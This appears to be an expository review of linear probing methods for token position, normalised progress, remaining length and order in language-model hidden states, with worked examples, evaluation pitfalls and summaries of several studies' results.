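# Linear probes for progress and order in the hidden states of language models

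## What is a linear probe, and what could "progress" mean inside a language model?

A linear probe is a small formula, usually a linear regression or a linear classifier, fitted to predict some property from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers fit the probe without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the network's activity contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

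Early probing work on language looked mostly for grammar and word meaning. More recent work looks for quantities related to time or order, such as how far a text has run, how much of it is left, or which of two facts came first. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, have a practical aim: a progress bar for users who don't know how long a model's reasoning will take. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, use the remaining length to test indirectly whether a model has committed to a course of action before it writes its answer.

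### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It generates them one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. A generated sequence, such as an answer or a chain of reasoning, is called a trace.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work in detail. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream,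 and its value at one layer for one token is a hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A ten-token answer produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, for a probe to use.

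Attention in these models is causal, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the fourth token is therefore the same whatever the model writes next, and it can hold information about later tokens only to the extent that the first four make them predictable. Later tokens can also attend to more tokens than earlier ones can. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) recovered position from the hidden states of models that lacked the usual explicit signal of each token's place. They conjecture that the model infers a token's place from the number of tokens that token can attend to.

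### The probe itself

For a numerical target, the whole probe is

prediction = w · h + b

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the paired entries and add up the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 3, 2) and b = 4, the prediction is 2 − 3 + 1 + 4 = 4. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states and the probe measures how far along it a state lies. Two states that differ only at right angles to w get the same prediction, however different they are otherwise. When the target is a category, the probe has one such list of weights for each category and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

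The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea to two 2015 studies of word vectors.

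The error fell because deeper layers laid information out more conveniently for the probes. Processing cannot add information about the input, so a deeper layer, taken as a whole, has at most as much of it as the layer below. (A single token's state in a transformer can gain information, since attention brings it in from other tokens.) Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a picture of a lion beside a page of the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

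The main reason for preferring a linear probe to a stronger one is that a powerful enough probe can do the work itself. Given the raw text, it could learn to count the tokens, and its success would not be evidence about the language model. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use only linear probes for this reason. Belinkov, however, reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That is right for total information, but a linear probe seems better for measuring what the model's own next layer could easily pick up, since attention and feed-forward blocks both begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream. The restriction may also make little difference to the results. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) tried a two-layer network as well as a linear probe for progress and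 saw no improvement.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the model may encode it in a form that no single direction captures.

### Six targets that pass for "time"

The label is the researcher's choice, and papers on time-like structure have chosen quite different ones:

- Absolute token position: how many tokens the trace has reached, counting the present one.
- Normalised progress: that position divided by the final length of the trace, a number between 0 and 1.
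- Remaining length: how many tokens are still to come before the trace ends.
- Order of items in a text: which fact, person or passage came first, which second, and so on.
- Dates of things described: when a person died, for instance, or when a film came out.
- Training order: which material the model met earlier in its training and which later.

The first three are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a model answers a puzzle about two children's ages with "She is nine, so he is six." The trace has ten tokens, counting each word, each punctuation mark and the invisible marker that ends the answer as one token.

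| Token | She | is | nine | , | so | he | is | six | . | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Normalised progress | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Remaining length | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Within this one answer, each row is a rescaled or reversed copy of the others, so a probe that recovers one recovers all three. Telling the three apart requires traces of different lengths. Suppose the model, run again on the same puzzle, writes "She is nine, and the question says he is three years younger, so he is six." This answer has twenty tokens, including the end marker. At the first comma, the position is still 4, but normalised progress is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the remaining length is 16 instead of 6.

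The two runs are identical up to that comma, so the hidden state there is the same in both, and no probe can give the right answer for each. If the two continuations are equally likely, a probe minimises squared error by predicting the averages, which are 11 tokens remaining and progress of 0.3. Absolute position is not ambiguous in this way, because it depends only on the preceding tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues account for the uncertainty by defining progress as the length so far divided by the sum of the length so far and the *expected* remaining length. At the comma this gives 4/(4 + 11), or about 0.27, slightly below the 0.3 average of the two realised values. In practice, they label each token using the one trace the model produced, as Eisenstadt and colleagues also do.

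The order of items does not depend on the distance between them. In both versions of the answer, "she" comes before "he", whether five or eight tokens separate the two words. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that when a model answers a question about one of several stated facts, part of its hidden state depends on the fact's place in the order of mention and not on token distances. Measurements on three main models and eleven others support this. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) similarly looks for an index of which entity came first, second or third.

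The date of a person or event doesn't depend on where the text mentions it. A sentence may mention Carl Sagan before Cleopatra, but *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) would still give Cleopatra the earlier label. Training order need not correspond to anything in the text or in the world it describes. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) created an artificial training order by training a model on six similar datasets one after another, then probed the model for the order of the datasets.

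### Monotone and linear

A readout is monotone if it only rises, or only falls, as the sequence advances. It is linear in time if equal steps along the sequence produce equal steps in the readout. A linear probe's readout need not be either, because "linear" describes how the readout depends on the hidden state, which can change in any way from token to token.

Take a text in five equal parts and three probes with these outputs:

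| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Probe B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Probe C | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Probe A is monotone and linear. Probe B puts the parts in the right order, but each step between its outputs is three times the last, so a straight line accounts for only 76 per cent of the variance (an R² of 0.76). Probe C swaps parts 2 and 3 but has a higher R², 0.88. A measure of rank order alone, such as Spearman's correlation, gives A and B perfect scores and C a lower one.

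The appropriate measure depends on the claim. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction along which the segments of a text fall in order from 1 to N, and B would meet that requirement as well as A. A progress bar built on B would be nearly useless, because it would move slowly for most of the text and then jump.

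A monotone readout can be less accurate than one that moves up and down. Merzouk and colleagues give a toy example in which the true remaining lengths are 4, 3, 2, 1. A predictor that guesses once, before the answer begins, and then counts down gives 9, 8, 7, 6, which is wrong by five tokens at every step. Their probe, which makes a new estimate at every token, gives 6, 3, 4, 1. The estimate rises from 3 to 4 when it should fall, but the average error is one token.

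### Decodable, represented, learned, used

Papers on probing often slide between four claims that need different evidence.

A quantity is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from hidden states outside the probe's training data, better than a predictor that never sees those states. Decodability means that the hidden states correlate with the quantity, but something else may explain the correlation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026), probes told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart with 100 per cent accuracy at one layer, but differences in the format of the tasks explained the whole result.

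Saying that a model *represents* a quantity means that its hidden states carry the quantity itself, not just other information from which a probe could work it out. Gurnee and Tegmark explain the difference with latitude. If a model encoded only which country each city is in, a probe could learn a typical latitude for each country and score well, even though only the probe would contain the latitudes. Similarly, a probe could track progress in a model that has no running estimate of it, by giving low numbers to tokens that look like a restatement of the problem and high numbers to tokens that look like a final answer.

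Philosophers usually ask for more than this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had available. For someone navigating by the map, it represents only the streets, because nothing they do depends on the ink. On this account, representation already involves use. Most probing papers use "represent" in a weaker sense, closer to the first two conditions, so it is clearer to reserve "used" for the other two.

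A quantity is *learned* if it is there because of training rather than the architecture. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights helped their probes. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, such layers cut the error from 8 to 2 per cent before any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a small nonlinear probe could recover token position from a randomly initialised, frozen transformer with random vectors as input. By contrast, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes for training order fell to chance on a model that had not gone through the staged training.

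Finally, a quantity is *used* if the model's computation depends on it. To test this, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction, or remove the information there, and check whether the output changes as expected. Belinkov cites mixed results, including a case in which removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions. Even a successful intervention does not always settle whether the model normally uses the quantity. Merzouk and colleagues lengthened and shortened a model's answers by adding their probe's direction to the residual stream, but they decline to call the estimate a "plan" because a direction that can control length during an intervention may play no part in the model's normal computation.

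## How is a progress probe trained and scored?

Training and scoring a progress probe requires a set of traces, a label for every token, the hidden states for those tokens, and separate traces for testing. Several seemingly minor choices in this process can change the score even when the language model stays the same.

### From traces to labelled states

The first step is to have the model generate reasoning traces. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues gave three reasoning models the same 25,175 mathematics questions and collected one trace per question from each model. Eisenstadt and colleagues used only 30 problems from each of two datasets, but sampled five traces per problem.

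Tokens can be labelled only after the trace is finished and its length N is known. Token j gets the label j/N for progress, or N − j for remaining length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sort j/N into ten equal bins.

The researcher then runs the finished text through the frozen model once and records the hidden state at every token. Merzouk and colleagues point out that this pass gives the same states as the original generation because attention is causal. Studies differ in which layers they use. Eisenstadt and colleagues use the last layer. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fit separate probes at about 29, 57 and 86 per cent of the model's depth. Merzouk and colleagues concatenate the states of all layers, so a probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has roughly 135,000 weights. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one should select that layer using traces outside the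 test set.

The result is a table with one row per token: a matrix A holding the hidden states, and a list y holding the labels.

### Fitting the probe

For a numerical target, a common choice is ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used for dates. It looks for the weights w that minimise

‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAw + λw = Aᵀy, and therefore

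w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. (Subtracting the average from each column and from the labels beforehand takes care of the constant b.)

If each hidden state is a single number h, the formula reduces to w = Σhy / (Σh² + λ). If h takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and the centred labels y are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the weight is 0.6/2 = 0.3 without a penalty and 0.6/3 = 0.2 with λ = 1. The penalty pulls predictions towards the average label. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental differences between training rows.

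For a classifier over bins, with weights w_q and a constant b_q for bin q, the probabilities are

p(q | h) = exp(w_q · h + b_q) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over tokens of −log p(correct bin | h). A token whose correct bin gets a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. A uniform guess over ten bins adds 2.30.

Merzouk and colleagues average over all tokens with equal weight, so a trace of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100. Averaging within each trace first would weight all traces equally, which would make a probe that fails only on long traces look better.

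### Holding out whole problems

If a researcher splits the data by shuffling individual tokens, the probe can score well by recognising passages it saw in training. Suppose a fifth of the tokens go into the test set, including token 500 of a 1,000-token trace. Tokens 499 and 501 are probably in the training set, with labels of 0.499 and 0.501 and, often, similar hidden states.

A probe for remaining length can use an even simpler shortcut, which is linear. Remaining length is N − j, and N is constant within a trace, so the probe needs only the token's position j and one number for each trace. Some features of the hidden state, such as those reflecting the topic, may stay fairly steady throughout a trace. A probe with thousands of weights can use them to match each of a few hundred traces to its N. If tokens are shuffled before they are split into training and test sets, this shortcut also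 works on the test set, but it fails on new traces.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, note that the states of one chain are "strongly correlated". They divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four. Splitting by question is safer than splitting by trace, because traces that answer the same question share a prompt and tend to have similar lengths. Eisenstadt and colleagues keep all five traces for a problem on the same side of the train-test split. With 30 problems split about 80 to 20, the test set has around six problems, so its thousands of tokens provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would.

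Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared splitting the data by trace with splitting it by problem. Their probe, a small transformer, predicts whether a reasoning trace will end in a correct answer. When they split by trace, 97.6 per cent of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace, but the overall score was almost the same as when they split by problem. For the smaller of their two models, the AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one) was 0.817 with the split by trace and 0.814 with the split by problem.

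A finer-grained result did depend on how the data were split. The researchers measured how much more often the probe wrongly approved traces that became unrecoverable partway through than traces that stayed recoverable to the end. The gap was 8.5 percentage points when they split by trace and 3.7 when they split by problem, so only the first exceeded the 8-point threshold they had set in advance. For the larger model, the choice of split made little difference.

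How much leakage distorts a score also depends on the probe. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On a Llama model, letting the same scientist appear in training and test raised one small neural network's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.904, but raised another method's only from 0.908 to 0.917. Grouped and ungrouped tests agreed to within 0.003 in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) and to within 2 percentage points in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example had a near-copy with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a random split, against 0.56 when the copies stayed together. None of these studies probed progress, but progress labels change so smoothly along a trace that splitting tokens at random between training and test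 seems likely to distort scores more than most of these splits did.

The same rule applies to everything else the researcher fits. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) standardises the hidden states with averages and spreads computed from the training groups alone. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leaving out one training row at a time, which suits their data because each row is a different person, place or event. If tokens were left out one at a time, their neighbours would still be in the training set, and the search would tend to choose too weak a penalty. For tokens, the search for λ should therefore leave out whole problems.

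### Traces that never finish

Researchers usually cap the length of a trace to save computing time. If the model reaches the cap, N is unknown, so the trace has no label. Merzouk and colleagues drop these traces, because treating the cap as the end would teach the probe to underestimate length. With a cap of 1,024 tokens and a Llama model, they dropped less than 0.5 per cent of the answers to grade-school mathematics problems, but between 31 and 37.5 per cent on a dataset of long reasoning problems.

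Discarding traces that reach the token cap biases the sample toward short answers. If half of a model's answers are 600 tokens long and the other half are 1,400, a cap of 1,024 leaves only the short ones. At token 300, every kept trace has exactly 300 tokens to go, whereas the average over all answers is 700. A probe trained on the kept traces would be badly wrong in use, but it would score very well on a test set filtered the same way, because in those traces a token's position determines the remaining length.

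Selection can also differ between models. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues keep traces above 16,000 tokens out of training and use them as a separate test of longer reasoning. Both models started with the same 2,518 test questions, but this rule moved 42 out of the main test for Qwen3-0.6B and 640, about a quarter, for Qwen3-4B, so the two models' main scores come from somewhat different questions.

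*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under token limits, keeps the capped responses and marks their natural length as unknown. Training for a remaining-length probe could also keep capped traces. If a trace was cut off at token 1,024, then at token 300 at least 724 tokens remained, so the loss could penalise only predictions below 724. Raising the cap is simpler if the computing budget allows it.

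### Ten bins in any order

The accuracy of a ten-bin classifier is the share of tokens for which the most probable bin is the correct one. Neither accuracy nor cross-entropy depends on the order of the bins. Suppose we rename the bins in both training and test data, so that the first tenth of the trace becomes "bin 7", the second becomes "bin 2", and so on. Moving each bin's weights to its new name produces a probe with the same probabilities for every token, and therefore the same cross-entropy and accuracy. Because we can do this for every probe, the best-fitting probes for the old and new names also match, whichever of the 3,628,800 possible orders we choose.

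An accuracy of 30 per cent, where guessing would give 10, shows that hidden states from different stages differ, but not that they lie in order. Cross-entropy loss also ignores order. *Unimodal Distributions for Ordinal Regression* (2023) explains that it treats confusing the first class with the second the same as confusing the first with the last.

Scalar regression, unlike classification, uses a single direction for the whole scale, so its fit depends on how the bins are numbered. For example, a trace might have five stages whose hidden states h are the single numbers 1 to 5, in order. A classifier that gives bin q the score qh − q²/2 always picks the right bin. At h = 3, the scores for bins 1 to 5 are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5, so it picks bin 3. If the bins are renumbered 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the classifier is still always right once its weights are relabeled to match, but the R² of a straight-line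 regression on the bin numbers falls from 1 to 0.09.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which weakens the test. If the ten stages formed ten tight clusters scattered at random, one direction could almost always assign them any ten values in any order. One check is to fit the regression again with the stage labels shuffled and see whether it does worse. A harder test is to leave one stage out of training and check whether the probe places its states between those of the neighbouring stages. If the clusters were scattered at random, the missing stage would land in the right place only by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test for dates, withholding a whole century or decade at a time.

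Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues report both accuracy and the average distance between the predicted bin and the true one. For their graphs, they compute expected progress by weighting the midpoint of each bin by its probability. For example, a probability of 0.6 for the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.4 for the next one gives 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.49. Unlike accuracy, these two measures use the order of the bins. The loss does not favour near misses over distant ones, so if the probe confuses the fourth bin with the fifth more often than with the ninth, states from neighbouring stages probably resemble each other. However, stages arranged in a circle would also produce this pattern, so it does not show that progress increases along a single direction.

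A probe can also be trained directly on order. The researcher takes pairs of tokens from the same trace and fits w so that w · (h_later − h_earlier) is positive, for instance by minimising log(1 + exp(−w · (h_later − h_earlier))). The constant b cancels, as does anything else that stays fixed throughout the trace. Random guessing orders 50 per cent of pairs correctly.

Using pairs can also cause leakage between the training and held-out sets. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe trained on differences between two responses. Its dataset held every difference twice, once with the sign reversed. In some cases one copy was in the training set and the other in the held-out set, so a probe that had fitted the first would automatically get the second right. The probe's reported accuracy was 84.5 per cent. For progress probes, the safe procedure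 is to split the problems before forming the pairs.

### Small errors and correct order

Mean error and rank correlation can favour different probes, as with these two sets of predictions for the same five tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Mean error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| Jumpy probe | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
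| Squeezed probe | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.244 | 1.00 |

The jumpy probe is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so its mean error is 0.10. Its predictions wrongly fall once, from 0.3 to 0.2, and the last two are equal. The squeezed probe's predictions never fall, but its mean error is only slightly below the 0.26 that always predicting 0.5 would give here.

The squeezed probe is wrong only in scale, since subtracting 0.49 from each prediction and multiplying the result by 20 gives exactly the true values. No rescaling can correct the jumpy probe's wrong step. Squeezing easily happens by accident, because a heavy ridge penalty squeezes predictions, as does uncertainty about how long the trace will be.

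A probe's mean error can be compared with that of two simple baselines. Over long traces, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean error of about 0.25, and predicting uniformly at random gives about 0.33. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) uses both baselines for progress in videos. A probe can't be expected to reach zero error, because the model could have continued differently from the same token. To measure this variation, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut traces at 3,000 points per model and sampled eight continuations from each point. The progress values implied by the continuations differed from their average by 0.027 for Qwen3-4B and 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B.

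Counting wrong steps can mislead in long traces. In a 1,000-token trace, true progress rises by only 0.001 per token. If a probe's readings had independent random errors of about 0.01, nearly half of its steps would go the wrong way, even though its rank correlation over the whole trace would be above 0.99. Comparing tokens 50 or 100 apart is more sensible. Rank correlation within one trace can also mislead, because a probe that only counted tokens would get a perfect score even if it couldn't tell a short trace from a long one.

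### Smoothing

Raw readings are often jagged, so researchers smooth them. Eisenstadt and colleagues use exponential smoothing, which mixes each new reading with the previous smoothed value. With equal weights, the jumpy probe's output becomes 0.30, 0.25, 0.43, 0.66 and 0.78. The drop between the first two readings shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, but the mean error rises from 0.10 to 0.16 because the smoothed value lags behind.

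Stronger smoothing can create order by itself. For example, a progress bar that shows the highest reading so far can never go down. If the readings were random numbers between 0 and 1, the bar would on average show 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 over the first five tokens. This rise would look plausible even if the hidden states contained no information about progress.

TRAIL, a system for scheduling requests to a language model, builds a countdown into its estimates of remaining length (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024, *Don't Stop Me Now*). It sorts remaining length into ten bins, each about 51 tokens wide, and uses a two-layer network to predict the bin. Before each new reading, the system moves about 1/51 of the probability in every bin to the next shorter one. It then multiplies the result by the network's new probabilities and rescales. The first step alone shortens the estimate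 by about one token for each token generated, so the estimate would count down until it neared the shortest bin even if every later reading were uninformative. This suits scheduling, since the true remaining length does fall by one each time.

A recurrent readout can learn the same thing. Eisenstadt and colleagues replaced exponential smoothing with a GRU, a small network that carries a memory from one token to the next, and describe its output as smooth and "monotonically increasing". Their raw linear readings sometimes dropped, often when the model started to check its answer by a second method. Smoothing out these drops may hide a real response to the text.

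The GRU's memory also lets it count tokens. To show how well a network can do by counting alone, De Boer and colleagues replaced video frames with random noise. Networks without memory always predicted 0.5, while recurrent networks came close to the error of a baseline that only counts frames. Training a recurrent progress probe on random vectors instead of a language model's hidden states would similarly show how much of its score remains.

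## Do hidden states carry a model's progress through its own output?

Engineers were forecasting the length of language models' answers before anyone probed for progress. If a server handles requests in order of arrival, a one-line answer can wait behind an essay. With length forecasts, the server could finish the short answers first. *OUTLETS* (2026) describes how the forecasting methods developed. Early methods asked the model to state the length of its answer in advance, which delayed the answer. Others gave the prompt to a small separate model, which had no access to the main model's hidden states. Recent methods use those states.

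Shahout and colleagues built their scheduler, TRAIL, this way. In a Llama model with 32 layers, layers 10 to 15 gave the best forecasts, and the average error was 2.66 times lower than that of BERT, a small text model that saw only the prompt. TRAIL revises its forecast at every token, while BERT makes only one, so the hidden states may explain only part of the improvement. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, report an error 29 per cent below that of the best rival method on a benchmark they built. *LEAP* (2026) cautions that a smaller error does not by itself make a server faster.

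A scheduler can use a forecast regardless of where it comes from. TRAIL's small network has about 2.1 million weights, so it may compute much of the forecast itself. Three studies since 2025 have used linear probes instead.

### Normalised progress

Eisenstadt and colleagues expected reasoning models to keep some estimate of how close they are to the final answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which write out their reasoning between two markers before replying. They used competition math problems from MATH-500 and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They called the weights of their linear probe the "thinking progress vector".

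On test problems, the predictions rose with true progress, but with a good deal of scatter. The error stayed low for both short and long traces, and grew only slightly when a probe trained on MATH-500 was tested on GSM8K. On one counting problem, the predictions still rose over the trace when the researchers changed the instructions, for instance by asking for quick thinking instead of slow.

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that models maintain an internal estimate of their place in the reasoning, but the evidence is thin. They show the errors only in graphs and don't compare them with a baseline that uses only position. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether the errors are low. Always predicting 0.5 would give a mean squared error of about 0.083, and dividing the token count by a typical length would usually do better. The test sets also contained only about six problems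 each. The researchers concede that they studied mathematics almost exclusively and looked only at the length of reasoning, not its breadth or the model's uncertainty.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used far more data (about 22,700 training questions) and smaller models (Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-4B). Their middle-layer probes predicted the correct tenth of the trace for about 30 to 36 per cent of tokens, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Wrong predictions tended to be close to the correct tenth. Accuracy dropped on the held-out traces longer than 16,000 tokens.

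They also compared the probes with a predictor that divides the token's position by the average trace length in the dataset, a comparison the earlier study lacked. The test used new traces from three mathematics benchmarks. Each model had six probes, two at each of three depths, one with extra information about the question and one without. The table gives the average error in percentage points of progress, and each row uses the best of the six probes.

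| Model and trace length | Number of traces | Best probe | Average-length predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, up to 16,000 tokens | 439 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | 388 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer | 36 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer | 30 | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer | 40 | 13.7 | 36.7 |

On the shorter traces, the best probes of the hidden states had errors three to five points lower than the average-length predictor. Choosing the best of six probes after the fact makes this improvement look slightly larger than it is. For Qwen3-0.6B, three of the six did worse than the average-length predictor. The table omits Qwen3-4B on shorter traces, where the best result came from a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write progress reports into its reasoning. The error was 14.4 points, compared with 18.8 for the average-length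 predictor.

The large gap for Qwen3-4B on long traces is weak evidence because the baseline does poorly there. Suppose the average length is 5,000 tokens and a trace runs to 20,000. A predictor that assumes the average length and caps its estimate at 100 per cent reaches the cap a quarter of the way through and stays there, so its average error is 37.5 points. A probe could beat it by detecting little more than that the reasoning is still going on. Each of the three long-trace rows is also based on 40 traces or fewer.

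Outside mathematics, simple length predictors did much better. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds, the fine-tuned models' progress reports were off by 16 to 27 points, while a predictor using the median length for each task was off by 1 to 12 points. An error of one point requires nearly all traces for a task to have about the same length. This predictor used the lengths of the test traces themselves, so nobody could use it in practice, but its accuracy shows that a model could score well on BBEH with little information about its reasoning. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues write that much of the signal they measured seems to depend on token position and expected length, and they describe their models as compact and their tasks as mostly mathematical.

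### Remaining length, before and during the answer

Merzouk and colleagues predicted remaining length in the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Five of their seven datasets contain ordinary questions. The other two contain instructions to count up to a number or down from it, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. One probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the whole answer. Another uses the state at each token of the answer to predict how much is left.

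At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's average error on the ordinary questions was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always predicting the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for predicting the median.

Some of that improvement is possible without hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to surface features of the prompt: its length in tokens, characters and words, and weighted counts of its words. Its predictions were off by 50.5 tokens, which is half of the probe's gain over the median. Most of that half could be had from either prompt length alone (an error of 52.4 tokens) or word counts alone (52.0). Long word problems tend to need long solutions, and a probe on hidden states can use that relationship too.

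Output length seems easier to predict from the prompt for reasoning models. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning began to predict the number of reasoning tokens on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. The correlation with the true number was above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 0.84 in their main example. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 would reduce the typical error to about 0.54 of that from a constant prediction. The ratios in Merzouk and colleagues' study were between 0.68 and 0.76 on the same dataset. Part of the difference may come from that study's token cap, which removed roughly 15 per cent of Llama's MATH answers, all of them long.

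Sheng and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. Their results also suggest a simpler explanation, that the states reflect how hard a problem looks. MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and the hidden states before the reasoning began shifted in nearly the same direction with each increase in difficulty. If hard problems take more tokens, a probe could predict the length from those states even if the model had not planned it.

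Once the answer is under way, the obvious rival is a countdown from a single guess. Merzouk and colleagues started it from the probe's own estimate at the end of the prompt, so any advantage over it must come from information that this estimate lacked. For Llama, the errors as a share of the constant median's were:

| | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
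| Countdown from the prompt | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| New estimate at every token | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

(MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions, OpenThoughts has problems that call for long reasoning, and TriviaQA has short factual questions.)

Across the three models, the estimate made at every token beat the countdown in 10 of 14 cases. It lost the other four by small margins, all on MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts. Two of the losses came on long reasoning, where a running estimate would be most useful. The probe may have had too little training data. On OpenThoughts, only about 500 of Llama's training traces remained after answers that hit the cap were removed, and the probe had roughly 135,000 weights.

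The probe has so many weights that it might fit any labels, so Merzouk and colleagues trained two copies on shuffled labels. They shuffled one copy's labels across a batch of answers and the other's within each answer, so that the second could learn an answer's average remaining length but not the order of its tokens. Scored against the true labels, the copies were off by 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for always predicting the median and 34.5 for the real probe. Knowing which answers are long therefore reduces the error by only a few tokens here, and nearly all the improvement comes from telling early tokens from late ones. The control rules out the possibility that the probe succeeds through capacity alone, but the probe could still be mainly counting tokens, because a count also separates early from late.

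A separate check on Qwen3-4B suggests that the probe does more than recognise the current word. Its error was high on the model's input embeddings, which encode only the token itself, then decreased through the middle third of the layers and levelled off.

Merzouk and colleagues also tested probes on datasets other than their training sets. They counted a transfer as a success if the probe beat a constant set to the new dataset's median, a value that the probe's training data did not provide. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 transfers, including 10 of 18 to the counting tasks. Probes trained on the counting tasks failed in all 22 transfers to ordinary questions.

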